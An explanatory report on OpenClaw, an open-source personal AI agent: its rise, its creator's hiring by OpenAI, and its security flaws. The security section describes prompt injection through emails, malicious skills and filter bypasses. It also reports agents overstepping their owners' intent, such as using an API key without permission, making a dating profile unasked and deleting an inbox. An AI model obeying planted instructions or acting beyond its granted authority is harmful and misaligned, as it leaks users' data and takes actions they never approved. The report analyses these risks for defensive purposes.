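# OpenAI's hiring of OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger and OpenClaw's move to a foundation (2026)

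## What is OpenClaw, and how did it become famous so quickly?

On 15 February 2026 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenClaw, the free AI agent that had made him famous over the previous few weeks, would move to a foundation, and he promised it would "stay open and independent".

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending an email or running a command, as well as writing text. People install it on their own computer and talk to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Anyone may read the code, change it and share it. OpenClaw was less than three months old on the day of the announcement.

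### Steinberger before OpenClaw

Steinberger's first company began when he tried to help a friend display a PDF on an iPad. He found that the existing tools did it badly, so he wrote his own. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, dates this to 2011, when Steinberger had six months free while waiting for a US work visa. His tool became PSPDFKit, a component that other companies build into their apps to display documents. In *A New Beginning*, Steinberger names Dropbox, Box and IBM among its customers.

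Steinberger spent 13 years at the company and then sold his shares, with the investment firm Insight Partners taking the majority. Roytburg reports an exit of €100 million in 2023, but Steinberger wrote in 2025 that he had sold three years earlier. In *Finding My Spark Again*, he describes himself as "very broken" after the sale. He travelled, partied, went to therapy and moved country, and for a long time wrote no software. In April 2025 he started on a small tool for analysing Twitter and discovered that AI models could now write the repetitive parts of a program. From then on he built things constantly, with AI doing most of the typing.

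Steinberger wanted, among other things, a personal assistant. He tells the story in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview from February 2026. In an early experiment, he loaded his WhatsApp messages into one of OpenAI's models and asked it what made a particular friendship meaningful. The answers moved his friends to tears, but he dropped the idea because he assumed the big AI companies would build such an assistant. By November none had, and he was annoyed enough to build one himself.

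Steinberger built the first version in an hour. It passed each incoming WhatsApp message to Claude Code, a programming agent made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and sent the answer back. He added support for pictures in a few more hours. He then took it on a trip to Marrakesh, where he used it to translate things and find restaurants, and absent-mindedly sent it a voice message. He had not built any support for voice, but the agent replied. When he asked how, it listed its steps: it had inspected the unlabelled file, recognised an audio format, converted it with a program already on his machine, found his OpenAI access key and sent the recording to OpenAI for transcription. The details come only from Steinberger, though programming agents routinely do this sort of thing. More worryingly, nobody had told the agent that it could use the key.

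### How a request travels through OpenClaw

A user might type "check me in for my flight" into WhatsApp. The project's home page already advertised flight check-in when the software was called Clawdbot, and AFP reported that the agent had checked Steinberger in for a flight to Tokyo.

The message first reaches the gateway, OpenClaw's central process, which runs around the clock on the user's laptop, a spare computer at home or a rented server. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one gateway per machine, which holds the connections to all the chat apps. WhatsApp and Slack package their messages differently, so a small adapter for each app converts them to a common format, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains. The gateway then matches the message to its session, the stored conversation it belongs to.

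Next the gateway sends the request to a language model, along with the recent conversation and a list of tools the model can use. OpenClaw has no model of its own, so the user supplies one, such as Anthropic's Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models, the Chinese model DeepSeek or a smaller model running on the same computer.

The gateway can also add notes from earlier conversations. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so OpenClaw saves notes about the user's preferences, projects and contacts as plain text files on the user's disk. The project calls this persistent memory. With it, a traveller would not have to repeat which airline she flies with or that she wants an aisle seat.

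The model now responds by requesting an action, which might be a search of the user's email for the booking reference. The gateway runs the search and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Step by step, it opens the airline's website, types in the reference, looks up the passport number in a saved document, chooses a seat and downloads the boarding pass. This loop continues until the job is finished or the model gets stuck. When the software developer Simon Willison asked his own copy which tools it had, it answered that it could read and edit files, run commands, search the web and operate a browser, as a screenshot in his *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026) shows. Those tools cover most of what a person does at a keyboard. Once the boarding pass is saved, the model writes an ordinary sentence and the gateway delivers it to WhatsApp. Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger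 on Building Clawdbot* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that Steinberger's agent ended the job by complaining about how bad the airline's website was.

Users can also teach an agent a task in advance by installing a skill. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes skills as small packages of instructions, scripts and reference files, and mentions ones for organising files, trading on financial markets and dating. A skill for flights might be little more than a page of directions for one airline's website. Users download skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry, and an agent can write its own.

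Because the gateway keeps running after the chat ends, the user can schedule tasks. On Monday, she could ask the agent to check her in for a flight when check-in opens on Thursday. Willison considers scheduling one of the two main attractions of this kind of software, along with controlling a home computer from a phone.

OpenClaw's home page emphasizes that all this runs on the user's own machine: "Your machines. Your data." The gateway, memory files and stored conversations are on that machine. But a user who picks Claude or GPT also sends the text of each request, and anything the agent has read while handling it, to Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers. Only a model that runs locally avoids this.

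The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. No future owner can take back the versions already public, even if they license new ones differently.

### Five names in ten weeks

The project changed its name so often that early articles about it can be hard to match up. Willison (2026) worked out the order of the names from the dated history of the project's README, the file that introduces its code.

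| Name | In the README from | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Warelay | 24 November 2025 | "WhatsApp relay" |
| Clawdis | 3 December 2025 | a claw and the TARDIS, the time machine in *Doctor Who* |
| Clawdbot | 4 January 2026 | a pun on Claude |
| Moltbot | 27 January 2026 | lobsters moult in order to grow |
| OpenClaw | 30 January 2026 | open source, plus the lobster |

Some accounts date the last name change to 29 January. *Introducing OpenClaw*, the project's announcement, presents the name as new that day. The README changed at 3:15 a.m. Central European Time on 30 January, when it was still the evening of the 29th in the United States.

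Steinberger named the software after his own assistant, "Clawd", a pun on Claude. The pun led an Anthropic employee to email him in January, as the project took off, and say that the name had to change quickly. Steinberger calls the email friendly and credits Anthropic with not sending a lawyer's letter first. He asked for two days, then received a second email saying that the company's lawyers were getting uneasy. He settled on Moltbot, a name suggested during a chaotic 5 a.m. session with the project's community on the chat platform Discord.

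The name change went badly. Cryptocurrency speculators, who had been pestering Steinberger for weeks, were waiting to grab the old names. On Twitter, somebody took the old account name in the roughly five seconds between Steinberger giving it up and trying to reclaim it for safekeeping. On GitHub, which hosts the project's code, he renamed his personal account by mistake, and strangers took its old name within about half a minute. They used the stolen accounts to promote tokens and distribute malware. A fake coin called $CLAWD reached a market value of US$16 million, according to the ADM+S Centre, before Steinberger publicly called it a scam. He told Fridman that he had come close to deleting the project but kept it going because other people had put time into it.

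Steinberger never liked the name "Moltbot" and replaced it three days later. This time he prepared in secret, using decoy names, and called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask whether "OpenClaw" was acceptable. The two were therefore in contact about two weeks before the hire. By then Anthropic, whose model had powered his first prototype, had written to him twice about a trademark. The dispute can't have helped Anthropic, though nothing Steinberger has said suggests that it decided where he went to work.

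### Moltbook and the rush of early 2026

Steinberger dates the start of the boom to the first days of January. A contributor had added support for Discord, so Steinberger put his own agent in a public Discord channel and let strangers watch him work with it and try to hack it. He had not yet built a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, and the agent's only protection was an instruction to obey nobody but him. People who saw the agent wanted their own. A well-known video maker took up the software, and its popularity began to grow.

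OpenClaw drew more attention in late January, when the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post. Owners of OpenClaw agents sent them there, and the agents posted manifestos and questions about whether they were conscious. In the most widely shared posts, they appeared to plot against their owners. Screenshots spread on social media, newspapers covered the story, and one reporter called Steinberger about the end of the world.

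These posts were much less remarkable than the screenshots suggested. Willison told *The New York Times* that "most of it is complete slop" and that the bots were replaying science fiction from their training data. Steinberger called it "the finest slop". Fridman suspected that people had told their agents what to write in many of the most alarming posts so that they could share the results. Nobody could tell from a screenshot how much an agent had done unprompted. Moltbook was still just as good publicity for OpenClaw, because readers who wanted to join in needed an agent and OpenClaw was the obvious one to install.

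Moltbook can't be the whole explanation, because interest was already high before it opened. When Steinberger was asked why his project had beaten so many well-funded ones, he said his competitors "all take themselves too serious". That is probably part of the reason, but two more practical ones seem at least as important. Most people already had the chat app and knew how to use it, so talking to the agent took no learning, even if installing it did. Steinberger was also working alone and for fun, so he could publish a tool with full access to its owner's computer at a stage when a large company would have worried about the consequences.

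OpenClaw's growth is usually measured by its GitHub stars. *Introducing OpenClaw* reported more than 100,000 at the end of January, along with two million visitors to the project in one week. Roytburg reports more than 145,000 by early February. Willison (2026) counted 196,000 on 15 February, the day of the OpenAI announcement, and the project's page showed 247,000 on 2 March. The project therefore gained about 3,400 stars a day in the two weeks after the hire, so the news did not noticeably put people off.

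A GitHub star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add with one click, whether they have installed the software or only read about it, and most people never remove it. The number of stars is therefore a fair guide to how many programmers have noticed a project and liked the look of it, but not to how many run it every day. It also leaves out everyone who uses the software without a GitHub account. OpenClaw's home page now cites a magazine profile's figure of "half a million systems" running the software, but that figure is from months later and measures something different, so it can't be converted into a number of stars or the reverse.

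OpenClaw's popularity may also have lifted shares in Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, which rose by as much as 42% on a Tuesday in mid-February, during a record two-day rally. *The Telegraph* attributed the rise to people buying the machines to run OpenClaw, but traders who spoke to Reuters were not sure of the cause, and the company's chief executive had also just bought shares. The use of "claw" as a common noun is firmer evidence of attention. Within a week of the hire, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was writing about "claws" in general, and Willison noted that the word was coming to mean any agent that runs on personal hardware, takes messages through chat and can work to a schedule. Smaller imitations such as NanoClaw were already appearing.

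By 15 February, OpenClaw had 600 contributors and 10,000 commits, the saved changes that make up a program's history. Fridman said Steinberger made at least 6,600 of them in January alone, by running between four and ten programming agents at a time. That is about two thirds of the total, but it is only a rough measure of his share of the work, because commits vary greatly in size and AI makes them quick to produce. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, Steinberger wrote that the project had outgrown what he could maintain alone, and that he was adding maintainers and trying to work out how to pay them.

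## What was announced in February 2026, and how did people react?

Steinberger announced the news in a short blog post on Saturday 14 February, and Altman followed with a short post on X the next day, according to the dates in Mijares Torres (2026), *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. Most people heard on the Sunday, when Steinberger also linked to his blog post from X.

Altman wrote mainly about OpenAI's products and secondarily about OpenClaw. *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* (2026) reproduces the full wording, in which he called Steinberger "a genius" and said that his work on personal agents would "quickly become core to our product offerings". Steinberger said more about OpenClaw and made more promises about it.

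| Subject | Steinberger's blog post | Altman's post on X |
|---|---|---|
| Personal agents | His next mission is an agent "even my mum can use" | They will soon be a core OpenAI product |
| Foundation | He is working on setting one up | OpenClaw will live in one |
| Independence | OpenClaw will stay "open and independent" | Open source, with no mention of independence |
| OpenAI's support | OpenAI already sponsors the project | OpenAI will continue to support it |
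| Steinberger's time | OpenAI has made "strong commitments" to let him work on OpenClaw | No mention |
| Other companies' models | The goal is to support even more of them | No mention |

Altman committed only to a foundation and continued support, so the promises that mattered most to OpenClaw's users came from Steinberger alone.

Neither man disclosed Steinberger's pay, his job title or how much of his week would go to OpenClaw. They also didn't say how much money OpenAI would contribute, who would run the foundation or who would own the OpenClaw name. Roytburg guessed at a "six-figure-plus offer", which is a very wide range. Reuters' headline, *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation* (2026), was premature because the foundation did not exist yet. It launched publicly in July.

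Shortly before the announcement, The Information's *OpenAI in Advanced Talks to Hire OpenClaw Founder, Others Connected to Agent Project* reported that OpenAI also wanted to hire "a handful" of the people who helped maintain OpenClaw, citing two people directly involved in the talks. Neither announcement mentioned these maintainers, although a foundation is less independent when all its main programmers work for one company than when only one does.

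### A hire, not a purchase

Neither text says that OpenAI bought anything, though many people described the deal as a buyout or an "acqui-hire", the purchase of a small company mainly for its staff. Steinberger had not built a company around OpenClaw, and the MIT licence already allowed OpenAI to use the code for free. OpenAI gained an employee who knew the software better than anyone and had a large following. Engadget's *OpenAI has hired the developer behind AI agent OpenClaw* reports that the main attraction was the project's popularity, more than its code.

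Reports of billion-dollar offers remain unconfirmed. Steinberger named no sum on the Lex Fridman Podcast, his longest interview about the offers. Fridman mentioned "billions" there, but he was guessing at what investors might put into a start-up, and he said he didn't know.

### Why Steinberger chose OpenAI

The Fridman interview appeared on 12 February, before the deal was final. Steinberger said he could carry on as before, start a company or join one of the large AI labs, of which Meta and OpenAI seemed the most interesting.

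OpenClaw was costing Steinberger between $10,000 and $20,000 a month. He passed all the sponsorship money on to the developers of the smaller programs it relies on, and OpenAI was already helping a little with free use of its models. He called the losses "fine", and after selling his last company he could afford even $240,000 a year, so Gizmodo was probably overstating the problem when it took these costs as a sign that "something had to give". But he doubted that donations could ever support the project. He gave the example of Tailwind, a popular toolkit for designing websites. He said its maker had to lay off 75% of its staff because AI agents now use the toolkit without anybody visiting the company's site.

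Steinberger could easily have raised money for a company, as every big venture capital firm was writing to him, but he had already spent 13 years running one. He also expected a company to create a conflict of interest. For example, if a volunteer contributed an audit log, which records everything the agent has done, an owner selling a business edition would have a reason to keep it out of the free one, because businesses will pay for that feature. The same conflict can arise at OpenAI, which wants to sell personal agents and now employs the man who leads a free one. Steinberger didn't explain why the conflict would be weaker there.

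A lab could offer Steinberger things he couldn't buy. In his blog post he mentioned a week in San Francisco with access to unreleased research. On the podcast he talked about wanting "the latest toys" and hinted at very fast computing through OpenAI's deal with the chip maker Cerebras, though a confidentiality agreement stopped him from giving figures. He wrote that building an agent his mother could use would take the newest models and "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". OpenClaw was a long way from that. A non-technical friend loved it, but Steinberger had to set everything up for him.

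Steinberger chose OpenAI, although Meta seems to have courted him more warmly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contacted him on WhatsApp to arrange a call. Steinberger suggested talking at once, and Zuckerberg asked for ten minutes to finish some coding. They then argued about whether Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex was the better programming agent. Zuckerberg spent much of a week trying OpenClaw and sending comments, both rude and flattering. Steinberger said he "didn't get the same on the OpenAI side", where he knew nobody. But he liked Altman and loved OpenAI's technology, and described himself as Codex's biggest unpaid advertiser. He compared the difficulty of the choice to a break-up.

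In the blog post, Steinberger said only that he and OpenAI shared a vision. *OpenClaw's creator on joining OpenAI and what's next* (Heath, 2026) describes his first interview since starting work there, over lunch at OpenAI's headquarters in late March. Steinberger said he hadn't planned to work at any company and was doing it because it was fun. He did not address the choice between OpenAI and Meta.

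Steinberger's condition for both companies was that OpenClaw stay open source, perhaps on "a model like Chrome and Chromium". Chromium is the open-source code underneath Google's Chrome browser. Anyone can build a rival browser from it, as Microsoft has done, but Google does most of the work and has the most say over its direction. Under that model, OpenClaw would have been open source but not independent. Two days later Steinberger promised it would be both, and in March he insisted to Heath that OpenClaw would be "little Switzerland", neutral among the AI companies.

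### Had he sold out?

Steinberger had expected this accusation. He told Fridman that if he announced a deal, people would say "Oh, he sold out", but the project would continue and might have more resources than before. He also said he wasn't doing it for the money.

The critics had a reasonable point, because OpenClaw appealed to people who wanted to keep their assistant and its memory on their own machine rather than with a large company, and its leader was now going to work for one of the largest. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the user sathish316 wrote that Steinberger had let down the community and "sold his SOUL.md", a joke about the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The user thought OpenClaw was valuable because it could take risks that no established company would.

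Steinberger's answer deals with money and survival, but the critics also worried about control. The licence doesn't determine which features get built next or whose models work best with them.

Another user, keepamovin, who develops a product called BrowserBox, saw the hire as a familiar tactic. In this view, a large company hires the makers of a popular free tool before they realise they could compete with it, because that is cheaper than buying an established company later. The user had turned down several such approaches. This may well happen to inexperienced developers, but it fits Steinberger badly, since he had already built and sold a company and wrote in his post that he could "totally see" OpenClaw becoming a huge one. Aurornis defended the hire on simpler grounds, and thought OpenClaw would make a poor business because its fans wanted to run their own software.

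### OpenAI's gain and Anthropic's loss

Gizmodo called the hire "transparently" an attempt by OpenAI to "win back its mojo". On this view, by early 2026 people thought of ChatGPT as a chatbot for everybody and Claude as the tool for serious programming. Agents were now the exciting part of the industry, and OpenAI needed someone famous for working on them. Vindobona's *From Vienna to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* made a similar case, seeing the hire as a welcome publicity win for OpenAI, which was losing well-known developers and under pressure from investors to find a profitable business model.

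Some programmers thought OpenAI hired Steinberger purely for publicity. On Hacker News, mjr002 argued that a few million dollars was nothing for OpenAI to pay for the maker of the best-known product built with Codex. A reader of *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* called it "a classic PR hire" and doubted that any of OpenAI's competitors would need more than about a week to copy OpenClaw's functions. Another reader replied that Steinberger had noticed, when the big companies had not, that a language model needs little supporting software because it can write much of its own. That reader argued that one more idea that good, kept exclusive to OpenAI, would justify almost any salary. OpenAI could easily have had both motives, and nobody outside the company knows which counted for more.

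CNBC's *OpenClaw's ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026) suggests a deeper reason for OpenAI's interest in OpenClaw. An independent developer had produced what Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang called "definitely the next ChatGPT". OpenClaw's users could also swap Claude for GPT and keep the same assistant. If that becomes normal, model companies will have to compete mostly on price and quality, and whoever makes the assistant will keep the customer. A lab with its own popular agent has some protection against losing customers this way.

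Critics blamed Anthropic for driving Steinberger away. AI Insight Log's *OpenClaw Founder Joins OpenAI, Highlighting Anthropic’s Biggest Strategic Misstep* points to legal letters over the name, and Ha (2026), in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*, also writes that Anthropic threatened legal action. Steinberger himself described the trademark complaint much more mildly. At least on the podcast, he was angrier that Anthropic had blocked a friend he had set up with OpenClaw, saying, "You just made someone hate your company." The friend had liked OpenClaw so much that he upgraded to Anthropic's $200-a-month subscription within days, but Anthropic's rules didn't allow him to use the subscription that way. After Anthropic blocked him, he moved to a $10 plan from its competitor MiniMax.

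Anthropic annoyed Steinberger more than once, but there is little evidence that it had a chance of hiring him, and so little basis for saying that it lost him. He didn't count it among the labs that interested him most. One reader of *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* recalled that Steinberger had declined an earlier job offer from Anthropic, but gave no source.

### Doubts about security

Security specialists had been warning about OpenClaw for weeks, and reports of the hire repeated their concerns. Mijares Torres mentions a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after he gave it access to iMessage. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* lists flaws in the code, badly configured installations and malicious skills. According to AIChief's *openclaw hype aside ai experts are not impressed*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, many experts thought these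 problems might make the software impractical for widespread use.

These specialists were mostly judging the software. The sharpest criticism of the hire itself came from TSiege on Hacker News, who wrote that OpenAI's talk of safety was now unconvincing. TSiege also thought OpenAI could easily have built something like OpenClaw but had feared liability for the harm it might do. A separate foundation would help with that problem, since the riskier software would not be an OpenAI product. Another user, nilkn, called the criticism premature and pointed to Steinberger's stated plan to make agents safer. Vindobona reports that Steinberger admitted putting "trust instead of security" first. In February nobody could tell which user was right.

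### The argument about Europe

Steinberger built OpenClaw while living in Vienna and London, so the news also revived an argument about why European programmers leave. Tech.eu's *Austrian creator of viral OpenClaw joins OpenAI* (2026) collects reactions from LinkedIn. A fellow Austrian wondered whether any European company had made a counter-offer. Another commenter complained that American technology companies absorb every promising start-up. A third blamed bureaucracy, saying Europe's leaders were still "aligning on a process" when American chief executives phoned Steinberger in person.

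A few days later, Steinberger replied to a professor at a European university who had asked on X why Europe couldn't keep him. Briefly's *OpenClaw creator says Europe's stifling regulations are why he's moving* reports that he said most people in the United States were enthusiastic, while in Europe they scolded him about responsibility and regulation. He said strict labour laws would get in his way if he started a company in Europe. He added that most people at OpenAI worked six or seven days a week and were paid accordingly, and that this would be illegal in Europe.

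That last claim is partly right. EU law entitles employees to a day off each week and limits the average working week to 48 hours, although countries may let individuals agree to work longer. Employees therefore generally can't legally work seven days a week, but they may be able to work six.

Dennis, a British commentator, read the post as a condemnation of Europe's AI regulation and culture of caution. But the laws in the passage he quotes cover investment protection, employee participation and labour, and would apply equally to companies outside AI. They are also obstacles to building a company, which Steinberger had just said he didn't want to do anywhere. Steinberger's complaint may fairly describe what European founders face, but it explains his own move less well than the reasons he gave Fridman, which concerned research, computing power and reaching more people.

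No European official is known to have answered him directly. Fudan University's *The Global Expansion of Open-Source AI Agents and the EU’s Industrial Dilemma* (2026), published on 26 March, found no significant policy response in Europe and no wave of products from European companies. In China, more than a dozen large technology companies had released compatible products within weeks, and several cities were offering subsidies. According to the Fudan article, Steinberger had moved to San Francisco, but Heath, writing the same day, found that he was still based in the UK and waiting for a US visa.

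### Predictions from that week

Much of the argument was about motives, which later events can't settle. Other comments were forecasts, and by December 2026 there was some evidence to check them against. Altman predicted that personal agents would quickly become a core product. OpenAI announced its own, called Dots, in September, but the announcement alone doesn't show that they have become central to its business.

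The most pessimistic forecasts were about OpenClaw. On Hacker News, the user tummler suspected that OpenAI had hired Steinberger "to keep him busy", and thought it had made him the usual promises companies make in such cases. Another user, sathish316, expected OpenClaw to follow Manus, an agent start-up that Meta had bought, and end up serving OpenAI's business customers. If they were right, work on the free version should have slowed or shifted towards what OpenAI needed.

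Aurornis predicted that users would drop OpenClaw for the next fashionable agent, as they had dropped earlier programming tools. ryanmcgarvey disagreed, saying he had built up so many scripts, scheduled tasks and stored memories that moving would be hard. Two others replied that he had made them all in a few weeks and an AI could soon remake them. Figures for regular use, unlike GitHub stars, would show whether users stayed.

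jrsj expected whatever Steinberger built inside OpenAI to be much more secure than OpenClaw. Steinberger's promise to support more models and companies is easier to test, since anyone can look up which models OpenClaw accepts in its public code.

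## How serious were OpenClaw's security problems?

OpenClaw's security problems were serious and of four kinds. The code had ordinary software flaws, which programmers can find and repair. Outsiders could plant instructions in something the agent would read. Users could install a skill written by a criminal. An agent could also do more than its owner intended, with no attacker involved. Researchers have counted the software flaws carefully, but they know much less about how often the other three problems caused harm. Nobody has a complete fix for planted instructions.

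### What a malicious email can do

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email the agent has opened together as text, and nothing reliably marks which words are instructions and which are only material to work on. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file, and the model obeys them as if the user had given them. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is summarising a web page and meets hidden text telling it to disclose private information instead.

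Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise her new email every morning. One message looks like a delivery notice but contains a paragraph in which a stranger asks AI assistants for a copy of a private document. If the model mistakes that paragraph for part of its task, it will send the gateway commands to find and email the document, and the gateway will carry them out because the user has allowed the agent to read files and send email. She will still get her summary, so she may not notice that the document was sent.

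The stranger could steal the data without a password or a software bug because the agent had access to private data, was exposed to untrusted content and could send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but it also removes much of the reason for having a personal assistant. Even checking in for a flight requires all three, because the agent looks up a passport number, reads the airline's website and fills in a form there.

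OpenClaw has access to a lot of private data. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists passwords, browser history, cookies and every file on the system among the things OpenClaw needs to work as designed. Rules about which commands an agent may run don't help much. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) point out that the software enforcing such rules receives a legitimate request from the agent and can't detect that an attacker prompted it. A good model may well ignore malicious instructions in an email, but an attacker can send any number of emails and needs only one to work.

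### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Software flaws are much better documented, because developers publish a notice called a security advisory when they confirm a specific flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted 470 advisories about OpenClaw, which came in three waves.

| Dates in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
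| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |

The first wave was a coordinated audit that ended two days after Steinberger's blog post about joining OpenAI. About 84% of the advisories therefore came after OpenAI had decided to hire him. The daily rate tripled right after the announcement, too quickly for the software itself to have become three times worse. Researchers look hardest at famous programs, and OpenClaw had just become more famous. It was also changing quickly, so some of the flaws may have been new.

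The gateway accounted for 121 advisories, including seven rated critical and 47 rated high. It is the worst place for a flaw because everything else in OpenClaw passes through it. Another 119 advisories concerned the interface to the chat apps. Several of OpenClaw's 15 adapters for these apps recognised approved senders by display name or username, which people can change, instead of by permanent account number, so an impostor could pass as an approved sender. On Telegram this was a deliberate convenience. The project had an automated test to confirm that usernames worked, and the fix changed it to confirm that OpenClaw rejects them.

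Another 77 advisories concerned the filter that controls which commands an agent may run. The filter checked a command's wording, but a computer can interpret the same wording in ways the filter's programmers had not foreseen.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of this to one design weakness. OpenClaw had no common rule about whom or what to trust, so each part made its own checks, and programmers repeated the same mistake in several adapters. Flaws in different parts could also combine. Three of them, none rated above high in severity, together let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. The project has fixed all three, but fixing each part separately doesn't prevent other flaws from combining.

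Only 11 of the 470 advisories, about 2%, concern the model's context, the text it works from. Prompt injection may still have been common, because an advisory describes a mistake that a programmer can correct, and the theft by email requires no such mistake.

Some users also exposed themselves to attack by putting OpenClaw's administration page on the public internet. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning about this from Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living. On a badly configured installation, a visitor to the page could read every password and access key the agent used. Updates to the code don't necessarily secure a page that its owner has left exposed.

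### What users reported

Advisories come mostly from people who deliberately look for flaws. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), published in October, examined what users and developers were reporting. The researchers, from York University in Toronto, collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July, used two language models to pick out 1,218 candidates, then read those themselves and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related on the project's GitHub page. Developers had closed 137 of those 180, though closing an issue doesn't always mean fixing it.

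Akhond and colleagues matched the reports against a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types. Failures to control access made up 35%, exposure of sensitive data 18% and injection 17%. Their injection category mixes prompt injection with ordinary failures to check input, so the 17% can't be used as the figure missing from the Texas A&M study.

The paper treats these as reports of concerns, not as confirmed, exploitable flaws. A Reddit post may describe something its writer only read about, and people whose agents work properly have little reason to post. The percentages therefore measure what people complained about, not the chance that a given user will be harmed.

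The researchers also extracted 543 pieces of practical advice from the replies to those Reddit posts, most often to give the agent less access (27%) or to isolate it from the rest of the computer (17%). They conclude that users were often making up for protections that OpenClaw lacked or had implemented weakly. Many of these users were evidently experienced, since a beginner would not think of giving an agent its own restricted GitHub key, as one commenter suggested.

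### Malicious skills

OpenClaw gives a skill's instructions directly to the model. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the model could not distinguish a stranger's skill from instructions its owner had written. Installing a skill therefore lets its author direct the assistant, which adding an ordinary app does not.

In January, Cisco's security researchers tested one third-party skill and found that it sent data out and injected instructions without the user's knowledge (*Personal AI Agents like OpenClaw Are a Security Nightmare*, 2026). They also found that the skill registry did too little vetting to keep such skills out.

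Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed another skill, which claimed to fetch stock prices from Yahoo Finance. Its instructions required the user to first install a helper program, which was malware. The skill did nothing else. An agent that passed on the request made it seem more credible, and users who complied ran the malware themselves, outside any limits OpenClaw placed on the agent's own commands.

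According to Wang and colleagues, Cisco also found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills. Most vulnerabilities are honest mistakes rather than signs of malice, and the figure covers skills for agents in general.

The project responded by announcing a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs at once. OpenClaw's security roadmap, *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, describes VirusTotal's scan as one of several checks on add-ons, along with the project's own scanner and human moderators. OpenClaw blocks installation of releases that the ClawHub registry has marked as malicious and quarantined.

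Scanning should catch known malware, but it is less suited to an add-on like the Yahoo Finance one, which contained no malware but told people where to get it. It also produces false alarms, and in one month the team closed about 460 appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly flagged.

### Agents that did more than their owners meant

When OpenAI hired Steinberger, one of the cases reporters cited was an OpenClaw agent that had sent hundreds of unwanted iMessages. The agent could do this without an attacker because its owner had given it the access it needed.

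Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to see what it could do and told it to explore sites for AI agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible partners. He had not asked for this, and he said the profile didn't represent him authentically. His instruction was very open-ended, and signing up to a site for agents is arguably a reasonable reading of it, but a human assistant would have asked before creating a dating profile for him.

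Experience with AI did not prevent problems either. Summer Yue, a director at Meta, said that her agent had deleted her entire inbox. Krebs on Security wrote that the episode "hardly inspires confidence in the road ahead". Akhond and colleagues quote another user, who went to sleep while his agent was stuck repeating a failed task. In six hours it used about two million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

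These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how many agents ran for months without trouble. But they show that giving an agent full access and vague instructions is risky, even when the software has no bugs.

A maintainer known as Shadow warned on the project's Discord server that if you don't understand how to run a command line, OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". Two weeks later, Steinberger announced that his next mission was to build an agent his mother could use.

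### China and Microsoft

In March 2026 the Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks because they were worried about data leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and energy use. The restrictions covered official workplaces and were not a national ban. They don't really conflict with the subsidies that several Chinese cities were offering, since a local government may want to support the industry but keep the software off bank computers.

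Microsoft's position changed more visibly. In February its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus as a security risk. By May the company was testing ClawPilot, a desktop program based on OpenClaw, on its own staff. Nadella may have changed his mind about the demand, or Microsoft may have objected to employees installing a powerful agent themselves while still wanting a version that its security team controlled. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub also helped the project with its security through a fund for open-source software.

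### The project's defence

Steinberger answered his critics in OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. He conceded that no program that can run tools and hold passwords is safe by default, but argued that most of the alarm was noise. Between 10 January and 30 April the project received 1,309 security reports. The maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. One type of report listed OpenClaw's ability to run commands as a flaw, although the program is designed to run them.

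The maintainers were judging reports about their own software, but their complaint is believable. In January the developers of curl, a much older and widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports because they were receiving so many worthless ones. But Steinberger's figures don't undermine the Texas A&M study. Outsiders can normally see only published advisories, so the maintainers had presumably accepted the 470. Even by Steinberger's count, the project confirmed more than 500 flaws in under four months.

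Steinberger also objected to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He complained that the researchers had switched off the guardrails, given the agents broad access to the computer and used no sandbox. The researchers later added a note that guardrails had been off. If his account is right, the paper is fair evidence about careless installations but not careful ones.

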